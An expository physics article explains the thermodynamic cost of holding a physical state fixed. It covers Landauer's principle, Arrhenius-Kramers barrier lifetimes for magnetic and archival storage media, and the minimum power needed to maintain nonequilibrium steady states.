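# The thermodynamic cost of holding a physical state fixed against noise and decay

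## What does it mean to hold a physical state fixed?

Keeping an object in a given condition sometimes takes a steady supply of energy and sometimes takes none. A stone can lie on the ground for centuries without any. A cell in a computer's main memory stores a bit as electric charge on a capacitor, but the charge leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite it many times a second. A warm body in a cold room constantly loses heat through the skin and keeps its temperature only as long as it burns food. Someone who checked all three once a minute would see no change in any of them, and could not tell from those checks which ones depended on a supply of energy.

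Thermodynamics, the physics of heat, work and disorder, explains the difference. The difference depends on how far the object's condition is from the one it would drift into if left alone, and how fast it drifts. Making this exact requires defining some terms, starting with "fixed".

### Tolerance, duration and probability

Nothing at room temperature is still. The stone's atoms vibrate, and air molecules hit its surface. The typical energy of these thermal disturbances is kT, Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature, or about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. A "fixed" stone is therefore one that stays within some tolerance, such as a millimetre, despite these disturbances.

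How long a small object counts as held fixed depends heavily on the tolerance chosen. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, built a one-bit memory from a glass bead two micrometres across, floating in water. A laser beam switched rapidly between two points about a micrometre apart, creating two wells where the bead could sit, the left representing 0 and the right 1. At high laser power the bead moved around the bottom of its well by some 50 nanometres (a figure that follows from the stiffness they report), and it hopped to the other well about once in 3,000 seconds. If the bead had to stay within ten nanometres of a point, the state would be lost almost at once, but if it only had to stay on the left, the state would last fifty minutes on average.

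An average escape time is still too loose a specification. If the bead has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of escaping in the next second doesn't depend on how long it has already stayed, then it has a 99 percent chance of staying put for only about 30 seconds, and a 99.9 percent chance for about 3 seconds. So to ask about the thermodynamic cost of holding something, we have to specify a tolerance, a duration and a probability. Chiuchiù, López-Suárez and colleagues (2017) specify all three in *Cost of remembering a bit of information*. They look for the least energy that preserves one bit for a stated time with at most a stated chance of failure, where the tolerance is the well the bit belongs to. A bit written as 1 starts out almost certainly in the right-hand well. If it is left alone, the probability of finding it in the wrong well climbs towards one half, at which point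 the memory holds no information.

### Entropy, equilibrium and free energy

That climb towards one half is an approach to equilibrium, the condition a system settles into when left alone with its surroundings, after which nothing changes on average. Entropy measures how widely a system's probability spreads over its possible microscopic arrangements. It is given by S = −k Σ p(x) ln p(x), where p(x) is the probability of arrangement x and k is Boltzmann's constant. The choice of well contributes k ln 2 to the entropy if the bead is equally likely to be in either well, and nothing if the bead is certainly on the left. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a system and its surroundings does not fall on average.

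A system in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature T can raise the total entropy in two ways, by spreading out or by shedding energy as heat into the surroundings. Free energy puts both into one quantity:

F = E − TS

where E is the system's average energy. Free energy is lowest at equilibrium. A drop in F is the most work anyone can extract from a change, and a rise in F is the least work that will bring the change about. For a one-kilogram stone lifted by a metre the rise is about 10 joules, or more than 10²¹ kT, which is why nobody has seen thermal jostling put a stone back on a shelf.

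Textbooks usually apply the formula to systems at equilibrium, and a memory that still holds its bit is not at equilibrium. Esposito and Van den Broeck (2011), in *Second law and Landauer principle far from equilibrium*, define F = E − TS for any distribution p whatever and show that

F(p) = F_eq + kT D(p‖p_eq)

Here F_eq is the free energy at equilibrium, p_eq is the equilibrium distribution, and D is the relative entropy, Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/p_eq(x)]. D is the logarithm of how many times more likely each arrangement is now than at equilibrium, averaged over the current distribution p. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The relation follows from substituting the equilibrium probability of an arrangement with energy E(x), p_eq(x) = exp[(F_eq − E(x))/kT], into the definition of D, which gives kT D = E − TS − F_eq.

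The bead makes a convenient example, reduced to its two wells. With wells of equal depth, equilibrium gives each a probability of one half, and the free energy held in the bit depends only on how sure its position is:

| Probability of the intended well | D | Free energy above equilibrium at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 (= ln 2) | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| 0.99 | 0.637 | 2.6 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ J |
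| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.08 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If one well is 20 kT deeper than the other, a bead at equilibrium has about a two-in-a-billion chance of being in the shallow well. D is practically zero for a bead that is certainly in the deep well and 20 for one that is certainly in the shallow well. The two states are equally definite and orderly, but their free energies differ because free energy depends on distance from equilibrium. Like the bead in the deep well, the stone on the ground is close to equilibrium.

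Without outside work, this distance can only shrink. *Recovery of the second law in fully quantum thermodynamics* (2025) gives the general reason. A process that only lets a system interact with a heat bath leaves the equilibrium state unchanged, and it cannot make any other state easier to distinguish from equilibrium. The formula for F(p) contains no timescale, however. When Bérut and colleagues turned the laser down, the energy barrier between the wells fell from more than 8 kT to about 2.2 kT, and the typical time between hops fell from 3,000 seconds to 10. In the two-well description, a bead known to be on the left holds the same kT ln 2 of free energy at either barrier height, but loses it 300 times faster at the lower one.

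### Preparation and upkeep

The work needed to put a system into a state is separate from the work needed to keep it there. Esposito and Van den Broeck consider a gas of N molecules in one half of a box. Its relative entropy compared with the same gas spread through the whole box is N ln 2, so compressing it into one half takes at least N kT ln 2 of work, about 1.7 kilojoules for a mole of gas at 300 kelvin. If a wall without leaks then closes off the empty half, keeping the gas in place takes no further work, because the gas is at equilibrium within the space open to it. If the wall has a pinhole, molecules leak through, and a pump must do work to return them for as long as the gas is to stay in its half. The state of the gas, including its pressure and free energy, is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to determine whether keeping the gas there takes work.

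The work done on a system, minus the rise in its free energy, equals the temperature times the entropy created by the process, and this is never negative. A state held steady has constant free energy, so all the work supplied to it goes into creating entropy, and holding it requires no work if no entropy is created. The intact wall creates none, while a leaking capacitor and a body losing heat create it continuously. The minimum power needed to offset these losses requires a separate calculation.

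The discussion so far has covered only thermal noise, the random kicks from surroundings at temperature T. General results are possible because these kicks have known statistics. Radiation, corrosion, impact and deliberate interference need separate treatment. A particle of radiation with an energy of one million electronvolts carries nearly 40 million kT, so a barrier that is ample against heat may give no protection against radiation. How often such particles arrive depends on the place, not on the temperature of the memory. Corrosion is a borderline case. It looks like external damage if the system is an iron bar, but if the system also includes the surrounding air, rusting is a slow approach to equilibrium. Interference by people or animals has no characteristic rate, and thermodynamics sets no minimum for the energy needed to resist it. A claim that a state lasts without any expenditure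 of energy is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of these disturbances it covers.

### Landauer's principle

Holding a state often means holding information, and discussions of the thermodynamic cost constantly cite a result that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. As Bennett (2011) states it in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, any operation that merges distinct logical states into one, such as resetting a bit to 0 whatever its earlier value, must raise the entropy of something other than the stored data by at least the amount the data lose. For one random bit, that amount is k ln 2. If the entropy leaves as heat, as it usually does, the heat is at least kT ln 2, known as the Landauer bound, which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin.

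A memory with a single molecule in it is enough to derive the figure; Plenio and Vitelli, in *The physics of forgetting*, use the same device. Take a box of volume V with a partition across the middle. A molecule on the left stands for 0, on the right for 1. To reset the box to 0 by a procedure that works in both cases:

1. Pull out the partition. The molecule now wanders through the whole volume. This takes no work.
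2. Push a piston in slowly from the right, at constant temperature, until the molecule has only the left half to move in. A one-molecule gas has average pressure kT/V, so the work is the integral of kT/V from V/2 to V, which is kT ln 2.
3. Put the partition back and withdraw the piston.

The energy of an ideal gas depends only on its temperature, which has not changed, so the kT ln 2 of work has gone into the surroundings as heat.

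Step 2 requires work because the procedure had to succeed without using the molecule's position. If the operator knows the molecule is on the right, the reset can be done without work. *Energy, Entropy, Information, and Intelligence* (2012) describes Richard Feynman's version of the box, in which two pistons move together and carry the molecule across. The gas presses equally on both, so the forces cancel. Bennett argues that copying a bit into a blank register also takes no work in principle, and neither does clearing one of two copies known to be identical, since each operation exactly undoes the other. Storing the bit takes no work either, because a molecule behind a partition stays there. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) reviews the theory and likewise concludes that gaining and storing information can be reversible, while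 the required entropy increase comes from erasure. Landauer's bound therefore sets no minimum work for storing a bit over time. It becomes relevant to upkeep when a mechanism repairs random errors and must then erase its record of each one to make room for the next.

Experiments support the predicted minimum of kT ln 2, or about 0.693 kT. Bérut and colleagues erased their bit by lowering the barrier between the wells, dragging the water past the bead so that the bead ended in the left well, and raising the barrier again. They measured less heat when they erased the bit more slowly, and their fit levelled off at 0.72 kT. Single runs varied widely and some absorbed heat, so the bound holds for the average, not for each erasure. However, the procedure sometimes failed, and the 0.72 kT comes only from runs in which the bead ended in the intended well. *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon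 biased thermal bath* (Dago and Bellon, 2026) lists confirmations in other systems, including electrical circuits, nanomagnets and trapped ions. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) also supports the link between heat and lost information, citing a test in which charge crossed a resistor without any loss of known information and the dissipation could be far below kT ln 2. Dago and Bellon erased a bit at 78 percent of the bound, but they do not claim to have broken it, because their feedback circuit kept a hidden trace of which side the memory had come from, and counting that stored information removes the shortfall.

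Researchers still disagree about what Landauer's principle covers and why it holds. *Entropy Cost of "Erasure" in Physically Irreversible Processes* (2023) objects that the molecule really is on one side or the other, and that an operator's ignorance of which is not thermodynamic entropy. Jacobs, in *Deriving Landauer's erasure principle from statistical mechanics*, obtains the bound from the field's standard postulates, so a critic has to say which postulate fails. Norton (2025), in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, also rejects the appeal to ignorance, but still derives a minimum of k ln 2 for any single procedure that resets either state and leaves no trace of the old one in the surroundings. He finds no minimum if a trace may remain.

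Norton's other objection matters more for anything that has to be reliable. At the molecular scale, a process that creates only k ln 2 of entropy is just twice as likely to be found complete as to be found back where it began. Odds of twenty to one require about 3k, and the odds grow exponentially with the entropy created. A dependable erasure therefore creates more entropy than the Landauer bound, and the excess goes to suppressing noise. Both the bound and Norton's additional entropy apply to carrying out an operation. Neither sets the rate at which a state uses free energy when nobody operates on it, and that rate separates the stone from the memory cell and the warm body. The remaining question is when preserving an outcome needs a continuing supply of free energy.

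## Which states last without any continuing supply of energy?

States that last without a continuing supply of energy are either at equilibrium or metastable. The surroundings have no tendency to change an equilibrium state. A metastable state could move to one with lower free energy, but only by crossing an energy barrier, and thermal noise very rarely supplies enough energy to cross it. A stone on the ground is close to equilibrium, while the magnetic pattern on a hard disk is metastable.

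A system at equilibrium recovers from disturbances on its own. When one of the bead's two wells is much deeper than the other, noise occasionally knocks the bead into the shallow well but also brings it back, so the chance of finding it there doesn't grow over time. This holds only while the surroundings stay the same. Ice needs no energy supply of its own to stay frozen in Antarctica or in a kitchen freezer, but the freezer needs one to keep its interior cold.

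Equilibrium also determines which state persists. The bead ends up in the deeper well regardless of which value was written, so a bit at equilibrium can hold only the value built into the wells. A bit that can store either value needs a barrier between the wells.

### The Arrhenius-Kramers law

The average time before noise carries a system over a barrier is

τ = t₀ exp(B/kT)

B is the height of the barrier, the energy the system must absorb from its surroundings to escape. A thermal fluctuation supplies that much energy with a probability of about exp(−B/kT), so the system needs about exp(B/kT) attempts. The prefactor t₀ is roughly the time each attempt takes. Svante Arrhenius proposed the exponential form in 1889, and Hendrik Kramers derived it in 1940 from the motion of a particle under friction and random kicks.

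Kramers's calculation also gives t₀. For a particle in a thick fluid, as *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) sets out, it is

t₀ = 2πγ / √(U″(well) |U″(top)|)

where γ is the friction, U″(well) is the stiffness of the well at its bottom and U″(top) is the sharpness of the barrier at its peak. More friction slows every try. A stiffer well or a sharper peak shortens it. The formula includes a factor of two because a particle that has just reached the top is as likely to fall back as to go over. When friction is weak, the particle's inertia changes t₀ but leaves the exponential alone.

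The laser-trapped bead fits the law well. Turning the laser down lowered the bead's barrier by about 5.8 kT, which should shorten the time between hops by a factor of about exp(5.8), or 330. The measured factor was 300. At both laser powers, t₀ works out to about one second, which is very long because water drags heavily on a bead that size.

A barrier is not used up by holding a state in place. When the bead climbs 5 kT towards the top and slides back, it returns the energy it took from the water as heat, and the barrier stays the same height. The hazard rate for escape is therefore the same after a billion failed attempts as it was at the start. The barrier needs no continuing supply of energy, and the only free energy that can be lost is what the state itself holds.

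### How high a barrier has to be

For small magnetic particles and many other solid-state systems, t₀ is usually taken to be around a nanosecond. Solving the law for the barrier gives B = kT ln(τ/t₀), so each tenfold increase in lifetime adds only 2.3 kT. A bit with a mean life of ten years has a 63 percent chance of being lost within ten years. For all of N bits to survive a time t with 99 percent probability, exp(−Nt/τ) must equal 0.99, so each bit's mean life τ must be about 100Nt. For a trillion bits, this adds kT ln(10¹⁴), or about 32 kT, to the barrier that would give a single bit a mean life of t.

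| Requirement, with t₀ = 1 nanosecond | Barrier |
|---|---|
| Mean life of one second | 20.7 kT |
| Mean life of ten years | 40.3 kT |
| One bit survives ten years with 99 percent probability | 44.9 kT |
| Mean life of ten billion years | 61.0 kT |
| All of 10¹² bits survive ten years with 99 percent probability | 72.5 kT |
| All of 10¹² bits survive ten billion years with 99 percent probability | 93.2 kT |

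Making the storage time a billion times longer raises the required energy barrier by about 21 kT, less than going from one bit to a trillion does. The barrier can be lower if some losses are allowed. In *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium*, de Vries, Schellenberg and colleagues (2013) assume that an error-correcting code can correct for the loss of one bit in 100,000, and find that 63 kT is then enough for a million years and 70 kT for a billion.

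These are small energies by the standards of chemistry. At 300 kelvin, 72.5 kT is about 1.9 electronvolts, while breaking a single bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6 electronvolts, or nearly 140 kT. Diamond, which is held together by such bonds, is metastable at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, where graphite has the lower free energy by a little over 1 kT per atom. Natural diamonds grow deep in the Earth, where diamond is the stable form, so only their time near the surface is evidence of how high the barrier is. Eruptions brought many of them up tens of millions of years ago or earlier. Surviving for 100 million years takes a barrier of at least 56 kT if t₀ is a nanosecond, and about 9 kT more if t₀ is nearer the period of an atomic vibration.

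Mean life falls just as steeply when the barrier shrinks relative to kT. Warming a memory with a ten-year mean life from 300 to 330 kelvin lowers the ratio of its barrier to kT from 40.3 to 36.6 and cuts its mean life to about three months.

### Magnetic grains

Hard disk designers use the law to make stored bits last. A disk stores each bit in a group of magnetic grains a few nanometres across, and each grain has the lowest energy when its magnetisation points one way or the other along a fixed axis. The barrier between the two directions is KV, where V is the volume of the grain and K, the anisotropy constant, is the energy per unit volume that holds the magnetisation to its axis. Designers compare this barrier with the thermal energy using the ratio KV/kT. *Thermally induced error* (Evans, Chantrell and colleagues, 2011) gives the established rule as a ratio above 60 for ten years of storage,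 and *New Paradigms in Magnetic Recording* (Plumer, van Ek and Cain, 2012) applies it at a drive's operating temperature of about 340 kelvin.

A ratio of 60 exceeds the 40 kT needed for a mean life of ten years, and the margin allows for uncertainty in t₀ and variation in grain size. Plumer and colleagues put the rate of attempts between 10⁹ and 10¹² per second, so t₀ may be a thousand times shorter than a nanosecond, which would use up 7 kT of the margin. If the average grain has a ratio of 60, one with 30 percent less volume has a ratio of only 42, and its mean life is about 55 years even if t₀ is a full nanosecond. For disks that store each bit on a single magnetic island, *Bit Patterned Magnetic Recording* (2015) gives a required average ratio of 67, which allows for a 10 percent spread in island size. *Graphene Overcoats for Ultra-High Storage Density Magnetic Media* (2019) gives a looser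 range of 40 to 60 for storage of up to ten years.

A grain's mean life depends so strongly on its size because the volume V is in the exponent. Halving the grain's diameter while keeping its shape divides V by eight. If the ratio of the energy barrier to thermal energy was 60, it becomes 7.5, and with a t₀ of one nanosecond the mean life falls from more than three billion years to about two microseconds.

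Measured values of t₀ for larger magnetic particles can be very far from a nanosecond. Delles and Dahlberg (2024), in *The Arrhenius Law Prefactor in Permalloy Mesoscale Systems*, made square dots of a nickel-iron alloy, 210 or 250 nanometres wide and 10 thick, and used a magnetic field to lower the barrier until the dots switched often enough to count. From over 14,000 dwell times they extracted 140 values of t₀, which ran from 10⁻² down to 10⁻²⁸ seconds. The smallest values are far too short to be the time of any physical attempt to cross the barrier. Their preferred explanation is that a higher barrier has more routes across it, and this extra entropy speeds up escape. They leave open whether entropy accounts for the whole effect. If t₀ were 10⁻²⁸ seconds instead of a nanosecond, the barrier would have to be 44 kT higher to give the same lifetime, so someone who measures only the barrier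 height may badly overestimate the lifetime.

### Archives, and lifetimes extrapolated from heat

To estimate whether an archive will last ten thousand years, engineers heat the medium to speed up its decay, measure the rate, and use the Arrhenius law to calculate the rate at room temperature. Under this law, the logarithm of the decay rate plotted against 1/T is a straight line whose slope gives B and whose intercept gives t₀.

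In *Ultralong-term high-density data storage with atomic defects in SiC*, Hollenbach, Kasper and colleagues (2023) estimated how long data would last when written as missing atoms in a silicon carbide crystal. An ion beam knocks silicon atoms out of place, leaving vacancies that glow under a laser. The group heated a sample at temperatures from 400 to 900 °C and measured how the glow faded. Their fit gives a barrier of 0.86 electronvolts, about 34 kT at room temperature, and an extrapolated lifetime of ten million years. With a t₀ of one nanosecond, a barrier of that height would hold for less than a week. The long lifetime comes from the fitted t₀ of about 0.6 seconds, roughly twelve orders of magnitude longer than an atomic vibration, which suggests that the vacancies don't disappear in a single hop. Six hours of heating at 400 °C barely changed the glow, so the points nearest to room temperature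 rest on very small changes. The group says that the error is very large over such a span, and commits only to a minimum of a few hundred years.

De Vries and colleagues used a pass-or-fail version of the test on tungsten lines sealed in silicon nitride. They calculated that one hour at 461 kelvin would expose any barrier too low for a lifetime of a million years. A sample kept at 473 kelvin for about an hour showed no damage under an electron microscope. Another survived an hour at 848 kelvin, which by the same reasoning implies a lifetime of 9 × 10²⁹ years. De Vries and colleagues call that figure "highly unlikely", and their hotter tests show why. After four hours at 923 kelvin, whiskers containing tungsten and oxygen had grown out of the surface, probably because the nitride had cracked and let air in. The calculation was based on tungsten atoms diffusing through the nitride, so it did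 not account for this kind of failure.

A high-temperature test measures whichever decay process is fastest at that temperature, but a different one may be fastest at storage temperature. For example, a medium might decay by one process with a barrier of 2.5 electronvolts and a t₀ of 10⁻¹³ seconds, and by another with a barrier of only 0.5 electronvolts and a t₀ of a minute. At 800 kelvin the high-barrier process destroys the data in about nine minutes, while the low-barrier process would take about a day. The experimenter therefore sees a clean exponential decay and extrapolates to a lifetime of 3 × 10²¹ years at 300 kelvin, although the low-barrier process erases the data in about 480 years at that temperature.

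De Vries and colleagues list other weaknesses. The data may be lost through a series of intermediate steps, each with a lower barrier than the single one in the model, in which case the medium decays much sooner than the test predicts. Barriers also tend to shrink as the temperature rises, but this makes the oven test underestimate how long the medium lasts at room temperature.

The best-known recent candidate is glass. Microsoft's Project Silica uses very short laser pulses to write data as small marks inside a glass plate. Microsoft Research's *Project Silica’s advances in glass storage technology* reports that the technique now works in ordinary borosilicate glass, the kind used in kitchen cookware, and could preserve data for 10,000 years. According to Physics World, the team repeatedly heated plates to 500 °C and extrapolated from the results to a lifetime of 10,000 years at 290 °C.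 Archives are kept far cooler than that, which leaves a wide margin against heat. Other work on laser-written glass claims even longer lifetimes. Zhang, Čerkauskaite and colleagues, in *Eternal 5D data storage by ultrafast laser writing in glass*, claim a "virtually unlimited lifetime" at room temperature for marks in fused quartz, and Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct-Readout Optical Archival Storage in Fused Silica Using QR Microstructures*, cite projections of more than billions of years. These estimates cover only how slowly heat erases the marks, not other damage to the plate.

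The reported lifetime also depends on how data loss is defined. *High-capacity optical long data memory based on enhanced Young’s modulus* reports a lifetime of more than 650 years at room temperature for gold nanorods in a hybrid glass, where the lifetime ends when the nanorods' fluorescence has fallen by half. The same glass would have a longer lifetime if the device reading it could detect a fainter signal.

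None of these archives draws power while the data sit unread. According to *Project Silica* (Black, 2026), one advantage of glass is that its data don't need to be copied or "scrubbed" (periodically read and corrected). Li and colleagues contrast such media with hard disks and solid-state drives, whose owners have to move the data to new devices every so often.

### What a barrier against heat doesn't stop

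When several things can destroy a state independently, their hazard rates add. Raising the barrier B reduces only the thermal rate. A trillion-bit archive with 72.5 kT barriers loses one bit to heat at room temperature about once in a thousand years. If fires reach the building once in 300 years on average, fire is the main limit on how long the archive lasts, and raising the barriers adds little.

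A particle can tunnel through a barrier without the energy to go over it. The chance per attempt is roughly exp(−2d√(2mB)/ħ), where d is the barrier's thickness, B its height in energy, m the particle's mass and ħ Planck's constant divided by 2π. This chance doesn't depend on temperature, so cooling the memory doesn't reduce it. For an electron facing a barrier of 1.9 electronvolts, the exponent is about 14 per nanometre, and if the barrier is thinner than about 5 nanometres, more electrons tunnel through it than cross it using thermal energy. A silicon atom is far heavier, so the exponent is over 300 for moving just a tenth of a nanometre through the same barrier, and tunnelling hardly matters. Data held in the positions of atoms are therefore less likely to be lost through tunnelling than data held as trapped electrons.

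Radiation can also damage a stored state. Hollenbach and colleagues chose silicon carbide partly because it resists radiation, but their own writing method shows that fast ions can alter it. They estimate that about twelve helium ions create one vacancy. A designer can protect against such damage by making the bit larger, adding shielding, or keeping several copies and repairing them, but repair requires a continuing supply of energy.

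Chemical attack, by contrast, opens a route around the barrier. At the same temperature, tungsten can oxidise if it is exposed to air but not if it is sealed in nitride. De Vries and colleagues name phosphoric acid, which etches the nitride, and wind-blown sand, which wears it away, and note that even an inscription in marble eventually erodes. They also list fracture, vandalism, theft and meteor impact, none of which an oven test can reveal. Four hours at 1,373 kelvin destroyed their sample completely, and the hot spots of a house fire can exceed 1,473 kelvin. A container or a well-chosen site lowers these risks, and something like a sealed vault in dry rock needs no power. A climate-controlled archive does need power, and de Vries and colleagues doubted that one would keep running for a million years.

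### Hard to lose and hard to change

A barrier that protects a state from noise also makes the state harder to change deliberately. Engineers of magnetic disks call their version of this conflict the trilemma. Denser storage needs smaller grains, because each bit must contain enough grains to give a clear signal. Smaller grains need a larger K to keep the energy barrier above 60 kT, and a larger K requires a stronger magnetic field to write. Plumer and colleagues report that the materials in write heads had stopped improving by the end of the 1990s.

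The industry gets around this conflict by lowering the barrier only during writing. In heat-assisted recording, a laser briefly heats the grains almost to their Curie temperature, at which a magnet loses its magnetisation. K falls sharply, a moderate field sets the direction, and the barrier returns as the grains cool. The laser uses energy at each write and none in the years between. Mishra, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Transition Induced Magnetic Domain Evolution and Magnetization Dynamics in FePt/FeRh Bilayers*, note that drives of this type are on sale, but that repeated heating to around 700 kelvin wears out the disk and the write head. To write with less heat, they added a layer of iron-rhodium, which becomes magnetic at about 350 kelvin and helps to switch the iron-platinum layer beneath it. Between 300 and 400 kelvin, the field needed for writing fell by 40 percent, compared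 with 8 percent without the extra layer. Part of the conflict remained, however, because K was a third lower in the double layer, and the switching temperature is only about 10 kelvin above the operating temperature that Plumer and colleagues give for a drive.

Lowering the barrier also allows noise to cause errors during writing. While the barrier is down, the grain goes to equilibrium in the field of the write head. Evans and colleagues calculate the chance that it ends up pointing the wrong way as exp(−2μμ₀H/kT), where 2μμ₀H is the energy difference that the field makes between the two directions. An error rate of one in a billion requires a difference of about 21 kT, which is hard to reach with small, hot grains because their magnetic moments are weak. Evans and colleagues conclude that write errors, rather than the loss of stored data, will limit heat-assisted disks to 15 to 20 terabits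 per square inch. Commercial drives store about 1.5 terabits per square inch, according to Mishra and colleagues.

A state can be made to last longer without becoming harder to write. Its lifetime depends on the total height of the energy barrier, while the field needed to write it depends largely on the barrier's steepest part, so a high barrier that rises gradually can still be crossed with a modest field. Vogler, Bruckner and Suess (2014), in *Calculating thermal stability and attempt frequency of advanced recording structures*, simulated grains built from a stack of materials with gradually changing anisotropy. These grains needed the same field to switch as uniform ones but lasted for centuries instead of tens of milliseconds.

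In practice, writing a bit takes far more energy than the height of the barrier it creates. Hollenbach and colleagues quote about 100 femtojoules per bit for solid-state drives, one picojoule for magnetic disks and over 100 nanojoules for laser-written glass. They estimate a minimum of 10 femtojoules for their own vacancies, excluding the power to run the ion microscope. Even 10 femtojoules is more than two million kT, whereas a barrier that holds a bit for a billion years needs only about 70 kT. The excess energy goes into making the change quickly and reliably with the available tools, and it is used only once per bit, however long the bit lasts.

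## What is the least power that holds a state away from equilibrium?

When the barrier around a state is too low to hold a system there for the required time, noise repeatedly drives the system out and something must repeatedly return it. If the returns balance the losses, the probability of each arrangement stays constant even though the system is not at equilibrium, a condition physicists call a nonequilibrium steady state. For example, a pump can hold a gas in one half of a box by returning the molecules that leak through the dividing wall.

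At equilibrium every transition happens as often as its reverse, a condition called detailed balance. A nonequilibrium steady state has a net circulation, in which molecules leave through the pinhole and return through the pump. This circulation continuously turns free energy into heat, which Speck and Seifert call housekeeping heat in *Integral fluctuation theorem for the housekeeping heat*. They distinguish it from excess heat, which a system gives off when a change in conditions moves it from one steady state to another. Housekeeping heat therefore measures the dissipation needed to maintain a steady state, and it is zero at equilibrium.

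One example is a bead in water that a constant force f pushes round a ring. The average housekeeping heat, which is the heat given off in maintaining the steady state, grows in proportion to time. If the force is strong enough to make any bumps along the ring negligible, this heat is released at an average rate of f²/γ, where γ is the friction coefficient. The bead is then equally likely to be anywhere on the ring, as it would be at equilibrium on a smooth ring with no force. A system can therefore dissipate far more than its distribution requires, so finding the minimum takes a separate argument.

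Upkeep also changes the best speed for moving between states. A slower change between equilibrium states wastes less energy, but a change between nonequilibrium steady states also produces housekeeping heat for as long as it lasts. *Optimal Driving between Nonequilibrium Steady States under a Dissipation Budget* (Sugie, Loutchko and Kobayashi, 2026) shows that a slow change along a given route produces excess entropy of at least L²/H, where H is the housekeeping entropy produced on the way and L is a measure of the route's length. Near equilibrium, the total entropy produced is smallest when the excess and housekeeping contributions are equal, and going slower than this produces more entropy. The paper's simulations of a simplified calcium pump, powered by the cell's chemical fuel ATP, agree with the predicted minimum.

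### A useful state that decays

Horowitz, Zhou and England (2017), in *Minimum energetic cost to maintain a target nonequilibrium state*, begin with a two-state system. In the good state two protein molecules are separate and can function, and in the bad state they are stuck together. The good state is higher in energy by E and decays into the bad one at a rate λ. Thermal noise separates stuck pairs at the slower rate λ exp(−E/kT). If the system is left alone, the ratio of good to bad occupancy settles at exp(−E/kT), which is about 1 to 22,000 if E is 10 kT.

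To hold the ratio at some higher value r, they add another route between the two states and drive it with a source of free energy. Cells do this with chaperones, proteins that use ATP to keep other proteins from clumping. The minimum power follows in three steps:

1. Count the net loss. If p is the probability of the good state and q that of the bad state, with p/q = r, the thermal route carries a net flow J = λp − λ exp(−E/kT) q from good to bad.
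2. Balance the loss. Let the driven route run from bad to good at rate u and from good to bad at rate d. In a steady state uq − dp = J. Because J is positive, u/d has to be greater than r.
3. Find the free energy per circuit. A pair that decays by the thermal route and returns by the driven one has gone once round a loop. The forward and backward rates round the loop determine the free energy the source supplies each time, which is E + kT ln(u/d).

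The system completes J net circuits per second, so the power is J times the free energy per circuit. Replacing u/d with its lower limit r gives

power/kT ≥ J (ln r + E/kT)

The E term accounts for raising the pair to the higher energy, and the ln r term accounts for moving probability from a state the system rarely occupies to one it occupies nearly all the time. Their sum is the logarithm of how many times larger r is than the equilibrium ratio. When r equals the equilibrium ratio, both the sum and J are zero.

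For a good state that decays once a second on average and lies 10 kT above the bad one, the bound gives:

| Ratio of good to bad, r | Least power, in kT per second | Least power at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.1 × 10⁻²⁰ W |
| 10 | 11.2 | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ W |
| 1,000 | 16.9 | 7.0 × 10⁻²⁰ W |
| 1,000,000 | 23.8 | 9.9 × 10⁻²⁰ W |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30.7 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ W |

Raising the ratio r from a thousand to a million makes the bad state a thousand times rarer and takes only about 40 percent more power. The decay rate λ matters much more because power is proportional to it, so a state that decays a thousand times faster needs a thousand times the power at the same r.

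Because the least power is proportional to λ, every 2.3 kT added to the barrier that protects the state cuts both tenfold. If the good state had a mean life of ten years instead of one second, holding r at 1,000 would take about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ watts. The power needed falls gradually as the barrier rises, with no threshold at which a state starts to need it. With a high enough barrier, the state lasts as long as anyone needs it without power.

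### Why fast control wastes less

A real driven route uses more energy than the minimum. In the two-state model, solving the balance in step 2 for u/d gives very nearly r(1 + λ/d), so each circuit uses an extra kT ln(1 + λ/d). If the driven route runs backwards at the same rate as the thermal decay, the extra is 0.7 kT. It falls to 0.01 kT if the backward rate is a hundred times the decay rate, and rises to 6.9 kT if the backward rate is a thousandth of the decay rate. In the last case, the power for r = 1,000 rises from 17 to 24 kT per second.

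A fast route carries large flows in both directions that almost cancel, and J is the small difference between them. Because the route runs close to balance, it produces hardly any entropy. A slow route must carry almost all its flow in one direction to offset the decay, which produces much more entropy. In both this case and the erasure experiments, the waste is small when the system can keep up with whatever is driving it. The bead released less heat when the experimenters worked slowly because it had time to adjust, and a fast control route lets the two populations adjust to the drive.

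Horowitz and colleagues tested the claim numerically on random networks of six states. As they allowed faster control transitions, the lowest entropy production they found fell to the bound.

### Any number of states

The general bound rests on a simple inequality. If transitions run forward at rate x and backward at rate y, they produce entropy at the rate k(x − y) ln(x/y), which is never negative. A controller's own transitions can at best contribute zero. The system's original transitions continue whatever the controller does, and the entropy they produce in the held state is unavoidable. Adding it up over all of them gives

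minimum entropy production = −k dD(p‖p_eq)/dt at the moment of release

D is again the relative entropy, which measures distance from equilibrium. Suppose a controller holds a system in a distribution p and is then switched off. The system starts to relax, and D starts to fall. The initial rate of this fall, multiplied by k, is the minimum rate of entropy production needed to hold the system in p. At a single temperature, the controller must supply free energy at least as fast as the state would lose it on release.

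Maintaining a 99 percent probability that the laser-trapped bead is in the left of two equal wells takes at least 0.98 × ln 99 ≈ 4.5 kT per hopping time. That is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴ watts at high laser power. At low laser power the bead hops 300 times as often, so the minimum is 300 times as high.

Chemical reactions follow the same rule. *Thermodynamic ranking of pathways in reaction networks* (2025) defines a "maintenance cost" for holding concentrations in a reaction mixture constant while the reactions run. For networks that obey detailed balance at equilibrium, this quantity equals the rate at which the reactions produce entropy.

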